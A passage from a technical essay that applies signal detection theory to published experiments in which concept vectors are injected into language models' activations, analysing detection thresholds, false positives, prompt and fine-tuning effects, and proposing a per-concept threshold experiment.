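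The model identified some concepts much more reliably than others. Even with the best prompt, it never identified "cats" or "bread", though it almost always identified "programming". Since a push towards talking about a concept would not help the model pick the right number, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that later layers have access to some information about which concept was injected. They do not claim that the model recognises this as a fact about its own state.

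"Suppressed" may be too strong a word for what happens in the final layers. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier vgel.me post on the same design, describes two rises in the "yes" reading. The first, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only with a strong injection and a long prompt explaining how introspection might work. The second, from layer 52 to about layer 61, appeared in every condition but was smaller on clean trials, those without an injection. The reading must fall again before the output on clean trials too, because the model gives "yes" a final probability of less than 1%. So a middle-layer "yes" does not always indicate detection, and the late drop is not specific to injections. The difference between injected and clean trials is more informative, as is how much of that difference is lost by the output.

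Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length. These raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. This is good evidence that the effect on the answers depends on the vector's direction. But the comparison is of the final output, so it doesn't show whether random vectors would also raise the reading in the middle layers.

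The late drop in Qwen and Gemma's gates may reflect the same mechanism, since both would turn a detectable difference into a "no". Their locations match only loosely, however, as Gemma's most important gate is about three quarters of the way through the model and Qwen's drop comes at the very end. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the link plausible but have not tested it. They also suggest that training may discourage claims of self-awareness, that such claims may be rare in the text models learn from, or that the model may fall back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar.

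### Which weak injections leave a trace?

Some injections clearly affect the model's internal activity even though it doesn't report them. Gemma never reported "monuments" at α = 4. Injecting it still activated carriers that lowered the top gate, as injecting "trees" did, but the gates did not fall enough to change the answer. As strength rose, the last token of the prompt also drew more on the injected tokens through attention, for both the 20 least detected and the 20 most detected concepts.

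Sometimes the injected concept influences the text even when the model denies detecting it. With "irony" injected, Gemma denied detecting a thought, then said it felt "like a character in a philosophical joke". With "silk", it denied the injection and wrote nothing related to silk. We can learn little from the second kind of answer about whether the injection registered internally, because the changes in Gemma's gates and in Qwen's middle layers would not be visible in the text.

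These injections are weak only relative to their concepts' thresholds, since other concepts were detected easily at the same α. There is less evidence about injections that are weak in absolute terms. The post by vgel.me includes a test at a quarter of the usual strength, with the long prompt that had helped at full strength. Only the second rise in "yes" appeared, and because it also appears on clean trials, the model could not detect an injection from it alone.

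Even a very weak injection changes the activations slightly, and a researcher can see the change by running the same prompt with and without it. The model has no uninjected run to compare with, so it has to distinguish the change from the ordinary variation between prompts. When the change is much smaller than that variation, d′ is close to zero, and the change is of almost no use for telling whether a concept was injected, whatever the model's criterion.

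Where this happens in Gemma depends partly on how sharp the tip of the inverted V is. If it is sharp, even a slight injection lowers the gates in proportion to its strength. If it is rounded, perhaps because carriers respond only to disturbances above a certain size, the weakest injections will hardly affect the gates. Measuring the gates at many strengths between 0 and 1, and comparing the change with their variation across clean prompts, would show which injections the model could in principle report.

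## Changes to prompt or training that move the detection threshold

An extra page in the prompt or a few hours of training can lead a model to report an injection that it would otherwise deny, even though the injection is no stronger. Either change may make the model more sensitive to injections, or only more likely to say "yes".

### Sensitivity or criterion: a worked example

When Macar and colleagues weakened refusal in Gemma at α = 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. We can't tell from these data whether sensitivity improved, because that depends on the true false-positive rate before the change, which may not have been exactly the observed 0%. It is clearer that the criterion loosened and the detection threshold fell.

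| | False positive rate | d′ | c | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, if the true rate was 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Before, if the true rate was 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.85 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| After | 7.3% | 1.8 | 0.55 | 1.6 |

The criterion fell in either case. The last column is again based on the assumption that evidence grows in proportion to injection strength. On that assumption, the threshold fell by more than half, so we can be fairly sure it moved, though we don't know why.

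The same problem affects every result below with no observed false positives, because a looser criterion may add too few false positives to detect.

### A page about introspection

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues greatly increased detection by changing only the prompt. Under the plain prompt, an injection raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document containing an argument that language models can introspect, an explanation of how attention gives later tokens access to earlier activations, and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document in the prompt, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

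These probabilities come directly from the model, so the small rates here don't depend on counting rare events. Sensitivity rose from a d′ of about 0.1 to about 2.15. The criterion also loosened slightly, but that change alone would have raised detection only to about 1%. The middle layers already distinguished injected from clean trials under the plain prompt, so the document probably helped existing information reach the answer. Even with the document, the model answered "yes" less than half the time, so the one strength tested was still a little below the average threshold.

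Some of the gain may come from a bias toward answering yes. Injections shifted answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but shifted answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the question about the injection.

The accuracy of the information also mattered less than one might expect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with five documents or none. They scored each combination by averaging the detection rate and the proportion of clean trials answered correctly, so random guessing would score 50%.

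| What the prompt describes | No document | Introspection document | Best other document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts injected into activations (true) | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| Weights retrained towards a concept (false) | About 52% | 84% | 61% |
| A concept made "more salient", method not revealed | 68% | At least 72% | 84% |

The 84% in the last row came from a prompt that included a page of meaningless Latin filler. With this prompt, the researchers asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. A model injected with the concept of bread could truthfully answer "yes" because bread was salient, without detecting the injection, so the high scores are weaker evidence of detection.

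Other documents mainly changed the criterion. When the prompt described the injection correctly but included a poetic text about salience, Qwen's probability of "yes" on clean trials rose to 47%, and an injection lowered it. The introspection document that had helped Qwen raised Llama 3.3 70B's false positive rate to 97% and cut its score from 75.2% to 37.9%, which implies that it said "yes" on only about 73% of injected trials. The lower rates of "yes" under injection fit Sridharan's suggestion that injections make a model less certain of whatever it was going to say.

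### Smaller changes of wording

Hints can make detection worse. Macar and colleagues tried a prompt that described injections as "strong associations" and as being on the tip of the tongue. With this prompt, both Gemma and Qwen3-235B detected fewer injections and gave more false positives than with the original. Together, these changes mean that sensitivity fell.

Telling a model how often to expect something can shift its criterion substantially. In *Represented but misread*, raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) by an average of 1.19 but sensitivity (d′) by only 0.14.

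The labels for the answers can change how readily a model reports an injection. In the localisation task of *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of clean trials when the ten positions had letters in alphabetical order, but on only 13% when they had digits in a shuffled order. On injected trials, it named the right position 46% of the time with the letters and 36% with the digits, so the labels affected its readiness to report an injection much more than its ability to locate one.

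### A vector that is always present

Macar and colleagues also trained a single bias vector on 400 concepts at injection strengths from 2 to 5. They added it to the output of one of Gemma's MLPs on every trial, with or without an injection. The target answer was either "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word" followed by the concept, or "No, I do not detect an injected thought." On 100 new concepts, the best version raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the introspection rate by 54.7, with no false positives.

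A vector that is the same on every trial contains no information about whether a concept was injected. It could simply push the model towards "yes" by a constant amount, and the logit lens shows a general "yes" direction in it. The vector also weakens the most important of the gates that normally favour "no".

Such a push could still leave the observed false positive rate at zero. Detection rose by 74.7 points, so it started at 25.3% or less. Suppose it rose from 20% to 94.7%, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 70. If Gemma's false positive rate was previously one in 100,000 clean trials, the same push would raise it to about one in 1,400, and researchers could easily see none. The result is impressive, but it doesn't establish that Gemma became more sensitive.

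Forced identification also improved, by 21.9 points. A push towards "yes" can't explain this because the researchers had already written the "yes". However, they had trained the vector on answers that named the concept in almost the same words. Macar and colleagues think the vector mostly amplifies abilities Gemma already has, by making its reports more assertive.

In one side test, they asked Gemma whether it had written a reply itself or someone had inserted it. Neither rate is zero, so a full calculation is possible.

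| | Inserted replies it disowned | Own replies it disowned | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the vector | 36.3% | 5.6% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| With the vector | 16.1% | 3.1% | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Here the vector made Gemma worse at telling whether a reply was its own and less willing to say that one was not. The vector's effect on detecting injected thoughts did not carry over to this closely related kind of self-knowledge.

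### Fine-tuning on injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report injected concepts, using 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16. They added each concept's vector only at the last token of the prompt, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Half of the detection examples contained an injected concept to report. The others were clean, contained random noise, or had a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. They then tested each model on 121 new concepts at strengths from 1 to 8.

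| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The threshold moved most clearly in Gemma 2 9B. Before training, the model reported no injections at any strength up to 8. After training, it reported 56% of injections at strength 1, which puts its threshold just below 1.

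None of the trained models gave a false positive in the main test, so those results alone can't show how much sensitivity changed. A separate test of Gemma moved the injection to the first, middle or last token and produced false positives at rates of 4% to 6%. Detection rates were 84% to 93%, which gives a d′ of about 2.6 to 3.2. That is high, but there is no comparable figure for the untrained model.

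The trained Gemma correctly answered "no" for 94% of random vectors that were as long as the concept vectors. This is better evidence that training improved sensitivity, because a general push towards "yes" should raise reports of any disturbance. Gemma also missed most vectors calculated by other methods, unless they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. Training seems to have taught it to treat a particular family of directions as evidence of injection.

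Training seems to do more than loosen the model's criterion for reporting a concept, because it also changes which internal direction counts as evidence. In the trained Gemma, the disturbances caused by different concepts gradually turn towards one shared direction by the final layer. In the untrained model they turn towards a different direction, and adding that direction to the trained model did not trigger detection.

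The researchers also trained and tested models with injections at other depths. Gemma detected 95% to 100% of injections from the halfway point onwards. A quarter of the way through, it detected 44% of injections but also reported an injection in every clean trial. Llama 3 8B detected 35% of injections at both earlier depths, 88% at two thirds and 77% deeper in. The exact rates should be treated with some caution, because the main results give Llama only 43.3% at about two thirds, and an appendix gives Gemma 12% at a quarter. In both sets of results, though, Gemma detects early injections poorly.

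The training lowered Gemma's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa halved the learned changes, the score recovered to 78.1%, but detection fell to 43%. Researchers can therefore adjust a model's readiness to report almost continuously after training, although they would need the false positive rate at each setting to know whether they are changing sensitivity or the criterion.

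Fine-tuning can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their own internal quantities, such as the activity of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when the researchers overwrote a value while the model was running, reports about late layers often did no better than chance. Including overwritten values in the training largely fixed this.

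Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training resembles this remedy, because the right answer depended on what they had added to the activations. But a model trained only on injected vectors may be no better at reporting states that arise without injection.

### Training a model to find the injection

Forced-choice training avoids the problem of a model's readiness to say "yes". In *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models on the ten-sentence test. The table shows the models' accuracy averaged over many layers and injection strengths, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

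| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

For the smallest model, varying the injection layer during training mattered. Training with injections only at layer 3 gave 28.2%, and training with random noise instead of concepts gave 14.9%. General ability declined slightly, with the score on a test of general knowledge falling from 49.1% to 46.7%.

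These gains show that training can make an answer depend much more on the injection, but they do not show that training lowers the threshold for reporting an injection.

Hahami and colleagues also argue that the training generalises. After a version of the training that also taught it to name the concept, the smallest model improved from 30.2% to 52.2% at picking the stronger of two injections, which it had not practised. Guessing gives 50%, so on average the model mostly just stopped favouring the weaker injection. At its best setting, however, it improved from 49.9% to 100%, so it learned to compare strengths under some conditions.

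### One direction, two prompts

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the effect of an intervention can depend on the prompt. The study tested six models that accept images as well as text. Each model had to state what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. When shown a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B reported 44.7% of injections at layer 37. It gave three false positives in 972 trials without an injection, so d′ was about 2.6.

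Small changes to the prompt sharply reduced the detection rate. Adding a statement that most trials were controls lowered it to 26.0%, as one would expect if Gemma adopted a stricter criterion. Asking about the injection before asking about the image lowered it to zero.

The researchers then looked for a direction that would restore the reports. They split the injected trials for half of the concepts into two groups by how strongly Gemma leaned towards "yes", and used the difference between the groups' average activations at layer 45 as the direction. They then added this direction while Gemma answered questions about the other concepts.

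When the injection question came first, this direction raised detection from zero to 80%. In 38.7% of trials, Gemma also named the right concept without claiming to see it in the image. It gave one false positive on 12 neutral images. With the standard prompt, the same direction raised false positives to 83%, and Gemma claimed to detect thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness" when nothing had been injected.

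Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues argue that the first result is more than a push towards "yes", because Gemma recovered the correct concept. This probably does not follow, because the injected vector was still present while Gemma generated its answer. Once Gemma had output "yes", the vector could have helped produce the word for the concept, as in the forced identification test.

A looser criterion could explain both results without any change in sensitivity. Under the standard prompt, the rise in false positives from 0.3% to 83% corresponds to lowering λ by about 3.7. With the injection question first, lowering λ by the same amount would raise a detection rate of 0.2%, which would usually look like zero in an experiment of this size, to 80%. One false positive on 12 images is compatible with a d′ from about 1.1 to 3.7, so many more clean trials would be needed to tell whether sensitivity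 changed.

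## Where misreports fall on the strength scale

In the published experiments, models miss nearly all of the weakest injections and fewer and fewer as strength rises, so misreports do not cluster around the detection threshold. Models' answers are least consistent at the threshold, but that almost follows from how the threshold is defined.

The table sorts errors by kind and by strength. "Weak" means the model reports few injections, and "near threshold" means it reports roughly a third to two thirds of them. "Strong" injections are well above the threshold or damage the output. The Gemma 3 figures come from Macar and colleagues, the figures for Gemma 3 with images from Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, and the Claude figures from Lindsey. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report the figures for Gemma 2, which they had trained to detect injections, and for Qwen 2.5 without that training. The Qwen3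 and Llama figures come from Lederman and Mahowald. "No number" marks cells for which none of these papers gives a figure, though some include a graph.

| Error | Clean | Weak | Near threshold | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Impossible | Gemma 3, α = 2: 89%. Trained Gemma 2, α = 0.5: 100% | Gemma 3, α = 4: 62%. Trained Gemma 2, α = 1: 44% | Trained Gemma 2, α = 2: 6% |
| False positive | Claude: 0 of 100. Gemma 3 with images: 3 of 972 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
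| Report with a wrong name or none | Already a false positive | Gemma 3, α = 2: 6% of injections | Gemma 3, α = 4: 13–20% of injections | No number |
| Injected concept "seen" in a blank image | Impossible | Gemma 3 with images, α = 0.1: 0% | Gemma 3 with images, α = 0.2: 23% | Gemma 3 with images, α = 0.4: 51% |
| Output breakdown | No number | No number | Qwen3-235B: rare at early and middle layers | Qwen 2.5 32B, α = 32: 55%. Llama 405B, α = 11: nearly all answers |

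The trained Gemma 2 has the clearest series of miss rates, at 100%, 44% and 6%. The series for Gemma 3 is shorter, and its misses include garbled answers, which the judge counted as denials. Gemma 3 missed or misnamed the concept on 95% of injections at α = 2 and on about 75–82% at α = 4.

Wrong names are the only errors in the table that might peak near the threshold. A model can misname a concept only if it reports an injection, and it reports few weak ones. If stronger injections are also easier to name, wrong names should become more common and then less common as strength rises. Gemma 3 gave the right name in about 43% of its reports at α = 2. At α = 4, it did so in 47% of its reports for the concepts it rarely detected and 66% for those it detected at least 90% of the time. But a rising chance of a report and a falling chance that the report gives the wrong name would produce such a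 peak without a margin for error.

Some models may not show this peak. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that accepts images, reported 61% of injections in the test by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues but correctly named the concept in fewer than 5%. Its wrong names would probably keep increasing as long as its reports did.

### Differences between concepts

At α = 4, Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments". The same α is strong for one concept and weak for the other, so the table's columns are only rough averages.

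Macar and colleagues divided their 500 concepts at a detection rate of 32%, which put 242 in the upper group and 258 in the lower. They chose this cut because it best separated the two groups' concept vectors. It is not a detection threshold, and Gemma could still miss a concept in the upper group two times out of three. At α = 4, Gemma's best setting, it missed about 34% of injections in the upper group and 91% in the lower, so the lower group accounts for roughly three quarters of all misses. Most of the errors at this setting therefore come from concepts whose own thresholds are probably well above 4.

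When concepts have different thresholds, the average detection rate can rise gradually with injection strength even if the model starts reporting each concept abruptly. If thresholds were spread evenly between strengths 2 and 8, and the model always reported a concept above its threshold and never below it, the average detection rate would rise in a straight line from 0% at strength 2 to 100% at strength 8.

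Gemma does not switch this sharply. At α = 4, 382 of the 500 concepts had detection rates above zero but below 90%, and the median was 30%. Signal detection theory can account for so many intermediate rates. If Gemma's false positive rate is 0.1%, λ is about 3.1, and the chance that it reports a concept with threshold T at α = 4 is

P(yes) = Φ(3.1 × (4/T − 1))

Any concept with a threshold between about 2.9 and 16 would then have a detection rate between 1% and 89%. A concept that Gemma missed all 100 times could have any threshold above about 10, or no threshold.

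Some of the intermediate rates may come from the prompt rather than from chance. The 100 trials for each concept used ten different trial numbers, and detection rose slightly as the trial number increased, though the ranking of the concepts stayed much the same.

Repeating an identical trial is a better test of consistency. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues sampled five answers for each of 150 concepts at one strength. An answer passed if Gemma reported an injection and named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. 32.1% of answers passed, and 70 concepts passed at least once. If every answer had the same 32.1% chance of passing, about 128 concepts would have passed at least once. If Gemma always gave the same result for a given concept, only about 48 would have passed. The 70 observed is much closer to 48, so Gemma was fairly consistent about most concepts, though at least 22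 gave mixed results. Every vector in this experiment was equally long relative to the activations, so length cannot explain the differences between concepts.

It is not clear what makes a concept easy to detect. Gemma did best with distinctive, concrete things such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. It never detected abstract concepts such as "irony" and "karma", but it also never detected "pillows" or "silk". Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* offers a partial explanation, based on three smaller models. The concepts these models located most accurately caused larger changes in the attention heads that control whether the model reports an injection. In signal detection terms, those concepts have a higher k.

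### Gaps in the published curves

Strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are too far apart to locate a cluster. With λ at 3.1, a model answers "yes" to a concept between 25% and 75% of the time only when the strength is between about 0.78 and 1.22 times that concept's threshold. When each strength is double the one before, at most one tested strength falls in this range for any concept, and for about a third of concepts none does.

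Lederman and Mahowald used finer steps in strength in Qwen3-235B, but mostly ran one trial per concept at each layer and strength. The curve for the trained Gemma 2 is also an average over concepts. Averaging usually flattens a curve, so single concepts in that model probably switch at least as sharply as the average.

We most need detection curves for single concepts, which the papers don't provide. Lindsey prints answers for the same concept at several strengths, but only as single examples. Macar and colleagues plot the activity of Gemma's gates against strength for individual concepts, but give detection rates for those concepts only at α = 4. They have released their code and list of concepts, so other researchers could produce the missing curves.

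The way researchers sample answers can also make a threshold look sharper than it is. Lederman and Mahowald used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words likelier, and kept only the most likely words, enough to cover 80% of the probability. If an answer depends on one choice between "yes" and "no", a "yes" with less than about a 27% chance at temperature 1 will never appear, and one with more than about 73% will always appear. The absence of false positives in their clean trials is therefore less reassuring than it would be at temperature 1. These sampling settings would also hide much of the inconsistency near the threshold. Real answers don't always depend on a single word, so the effect may be smaller.

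Misses rise again at high strengths if the judge counts garbled answers as denials, but may not if the researchers discard them. The main Llama results leave out strengths 3 to 6, where misses were most common.

Other choices raise the success rates more directly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose the best layer and strength using 50 concepts, and Gemma's success rate fell from 38% on those concepts to 33% on 100 new ones, a modest drop that could be chance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* kept only the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately in preliminary trials. This is reasonable for studying how the models succeed, but would be poor for estimating how often they fail.

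### Which theory fits which errors?

A margin-for-error principle predicts that a model will fail to know that an injection is under way only when the injection's strength is just above zero. Misses at weak strengths are compatible with this, but they continue at strengths well beyond any margin we have independent reason to accept. Signal detection theory fits the misses better because it also predicts how they decline as strength increases.

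The trained Gemma 2 provides some further support. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained it to report injections at strengths including 0.5, yet it still missed every injection at that strength, so mere reluctance to say "yes" probably doesn't explain the misses. If the evidence from such a weak injection is nearly the same as on a clean trial, a model that has also learned to avoid false positives will do best to deny an injection in both cases.

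Errors most plausibly cluster when the model judges whether an injection is stronger than a reference. In Hahami and colleagues' earlier test, Llama made more mistakes when the two strengths were closer together, as both the margin principle and signal detection theory predict. But these mistakes cluster around the reference, which the researcher chooses. Llama also did better with strengths of 3 and 7 than with 2 and 6, although the difference is 4 in both cases. This fits the simple formula poorly, so the evidence may not grow in exact proportion to strength.

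The remaining condition, "I would report this injection", has no errors to count because none of these experiments tests whether a model can predict its own reports. Gemma gives mixed answers for some concepts, but this inconsistency is different from being wrong about its own behaviour.

Neither theory alone explains the failures at high strengths. A strong injection is far from the boundary at zero, so the margin principle gives no reason to expect ignorance. The signal detection formula fits these failures only if we also assume that strong injections interfere with the model's ability to answer.

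This interference does not always produce garbled text. The version of Qwen 2.5 32B trained to detect injections stayed fluent at strengths that made the untrained version incoherent. But its ability to report injections evidently did not make it less susceptible to them. When researchers injected vectors meant to cause particular wrong answers to factual questions, the trained version gave those answers 34.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the untrained one.

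In the image experiment, stronger injections led Gemma to claim more often that it could see the concept in a blank grey picture. Gemma had access to the concept but was wrong about where the concept came from. If this error came from a narrow margin, we would expect it to become less common further from zero.

### An experiment around each concept's own threshold

A better test would set the strengths separately for each concept. A researcher could choose 40 concepts at random, without first checking how well the model detects them, and scale their vectors to the same length relative to the activations. She would estimate each concept's threshold in preliminary trials, then inject the concept at 0.25, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times that strength. If the output broke down before the model reported half of a concept's injections, she would record that concept as having no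 measurable threshold rather than replace it with an easier one.

With 200 repeats at each strength, the standard error would be at most 3.5 percentage points. This would take 80,000 injections, not many more than the 61,575 that Lederman and Mahowald ran in Qwen. Another 3,000 clean trials without a false positive would show that the true false positive rate was below 0.1%. The clean trials should vary the trial number and wording, since both can affect that rate. The experimenter should sample at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely words, and record garbled answers separately from denials.

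She would ask about all three conditions. To compare strengths, she could adapt the two-sentence test in Hahami and colleagues' *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, which gives each concept 20 trials, each with a new pair of sentences. In her version, one strength would be the reference, set in turn at 0.7, 1 and 1.5 times the concept's threshold. The original test worked best at early layers in Llama, while Gemma detects injections best in its middle layers, so she would first have to find a layer at which the model could both compare strengths and detect injections.

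| Question to the model | If errors follow the boundary in the question | If errors follow the detection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Is an injection under way? | Misses fall steadily as strength rises | Misses peak near the threshold |
| Which injection is stronger? | Errors peak at the reference, and move when it moves | Errors stay near the threshold |
| Would you report an injection this strong? | Errors peak near the threshold | Errors peak near the threshold |

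The last question cannot distinguish between the two possibilities, but it would test whether the model's reports and its opinion about what it would report are constitutively linked. If they are, the model should make few errors even at the threshold.

The comparisons could also test signal detection theory in a way that the margin principle does not. The theory uses the same k for detecting a concept and for comparing two injections of it. If the evidence from each injection varies independently, the model should pick the stronger one with probability

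P(correct) = Φ(k|α₁ − α₂|/√2)

With λ at 3.1, a concept with a threshold of 2 has a k of about 1.55, and the model should be right about 86% of the time when the strengths differ by 1. For a concept with a threshold of 4, k is half as large and accuracy should be about 71%. Concepts that are easier to detect should therefore also be easier to compare, by a predictable amount. The margin principle is compatible with this result but doesn't predict it, so failing to find it would count against the simple signal detection model but not against the margin principle.

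She would also need to know the strength at which injection starts to damage the model's judgement in general. In their tool-calling experiments, Dong and colleagues plot d′ and the criterion against strength and look for strengths at which d′ stays within 25% of its original value. One of their models had no such strength. The same method would work here with ordinary factual questions, half of which should be answered "yes". If d′ on those questions fell at the strengths where the model stopped reporting injections, general damage would be the more likely explanation.

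An easier first step would be to reanalyse the trials Lederman and Mahowald have already run on Qwen. For each concept and layer, they have one answer at each of five closely spaced strengths. If each concept switches sharply, its coherent answers should change from "no" to "yes" at most once as strength rises. Frequent changes back to "no" would suggest that answers are inconsistent over a wider range of strengths, although the sampling settings they used would make these changes rarer than at temperature 1.
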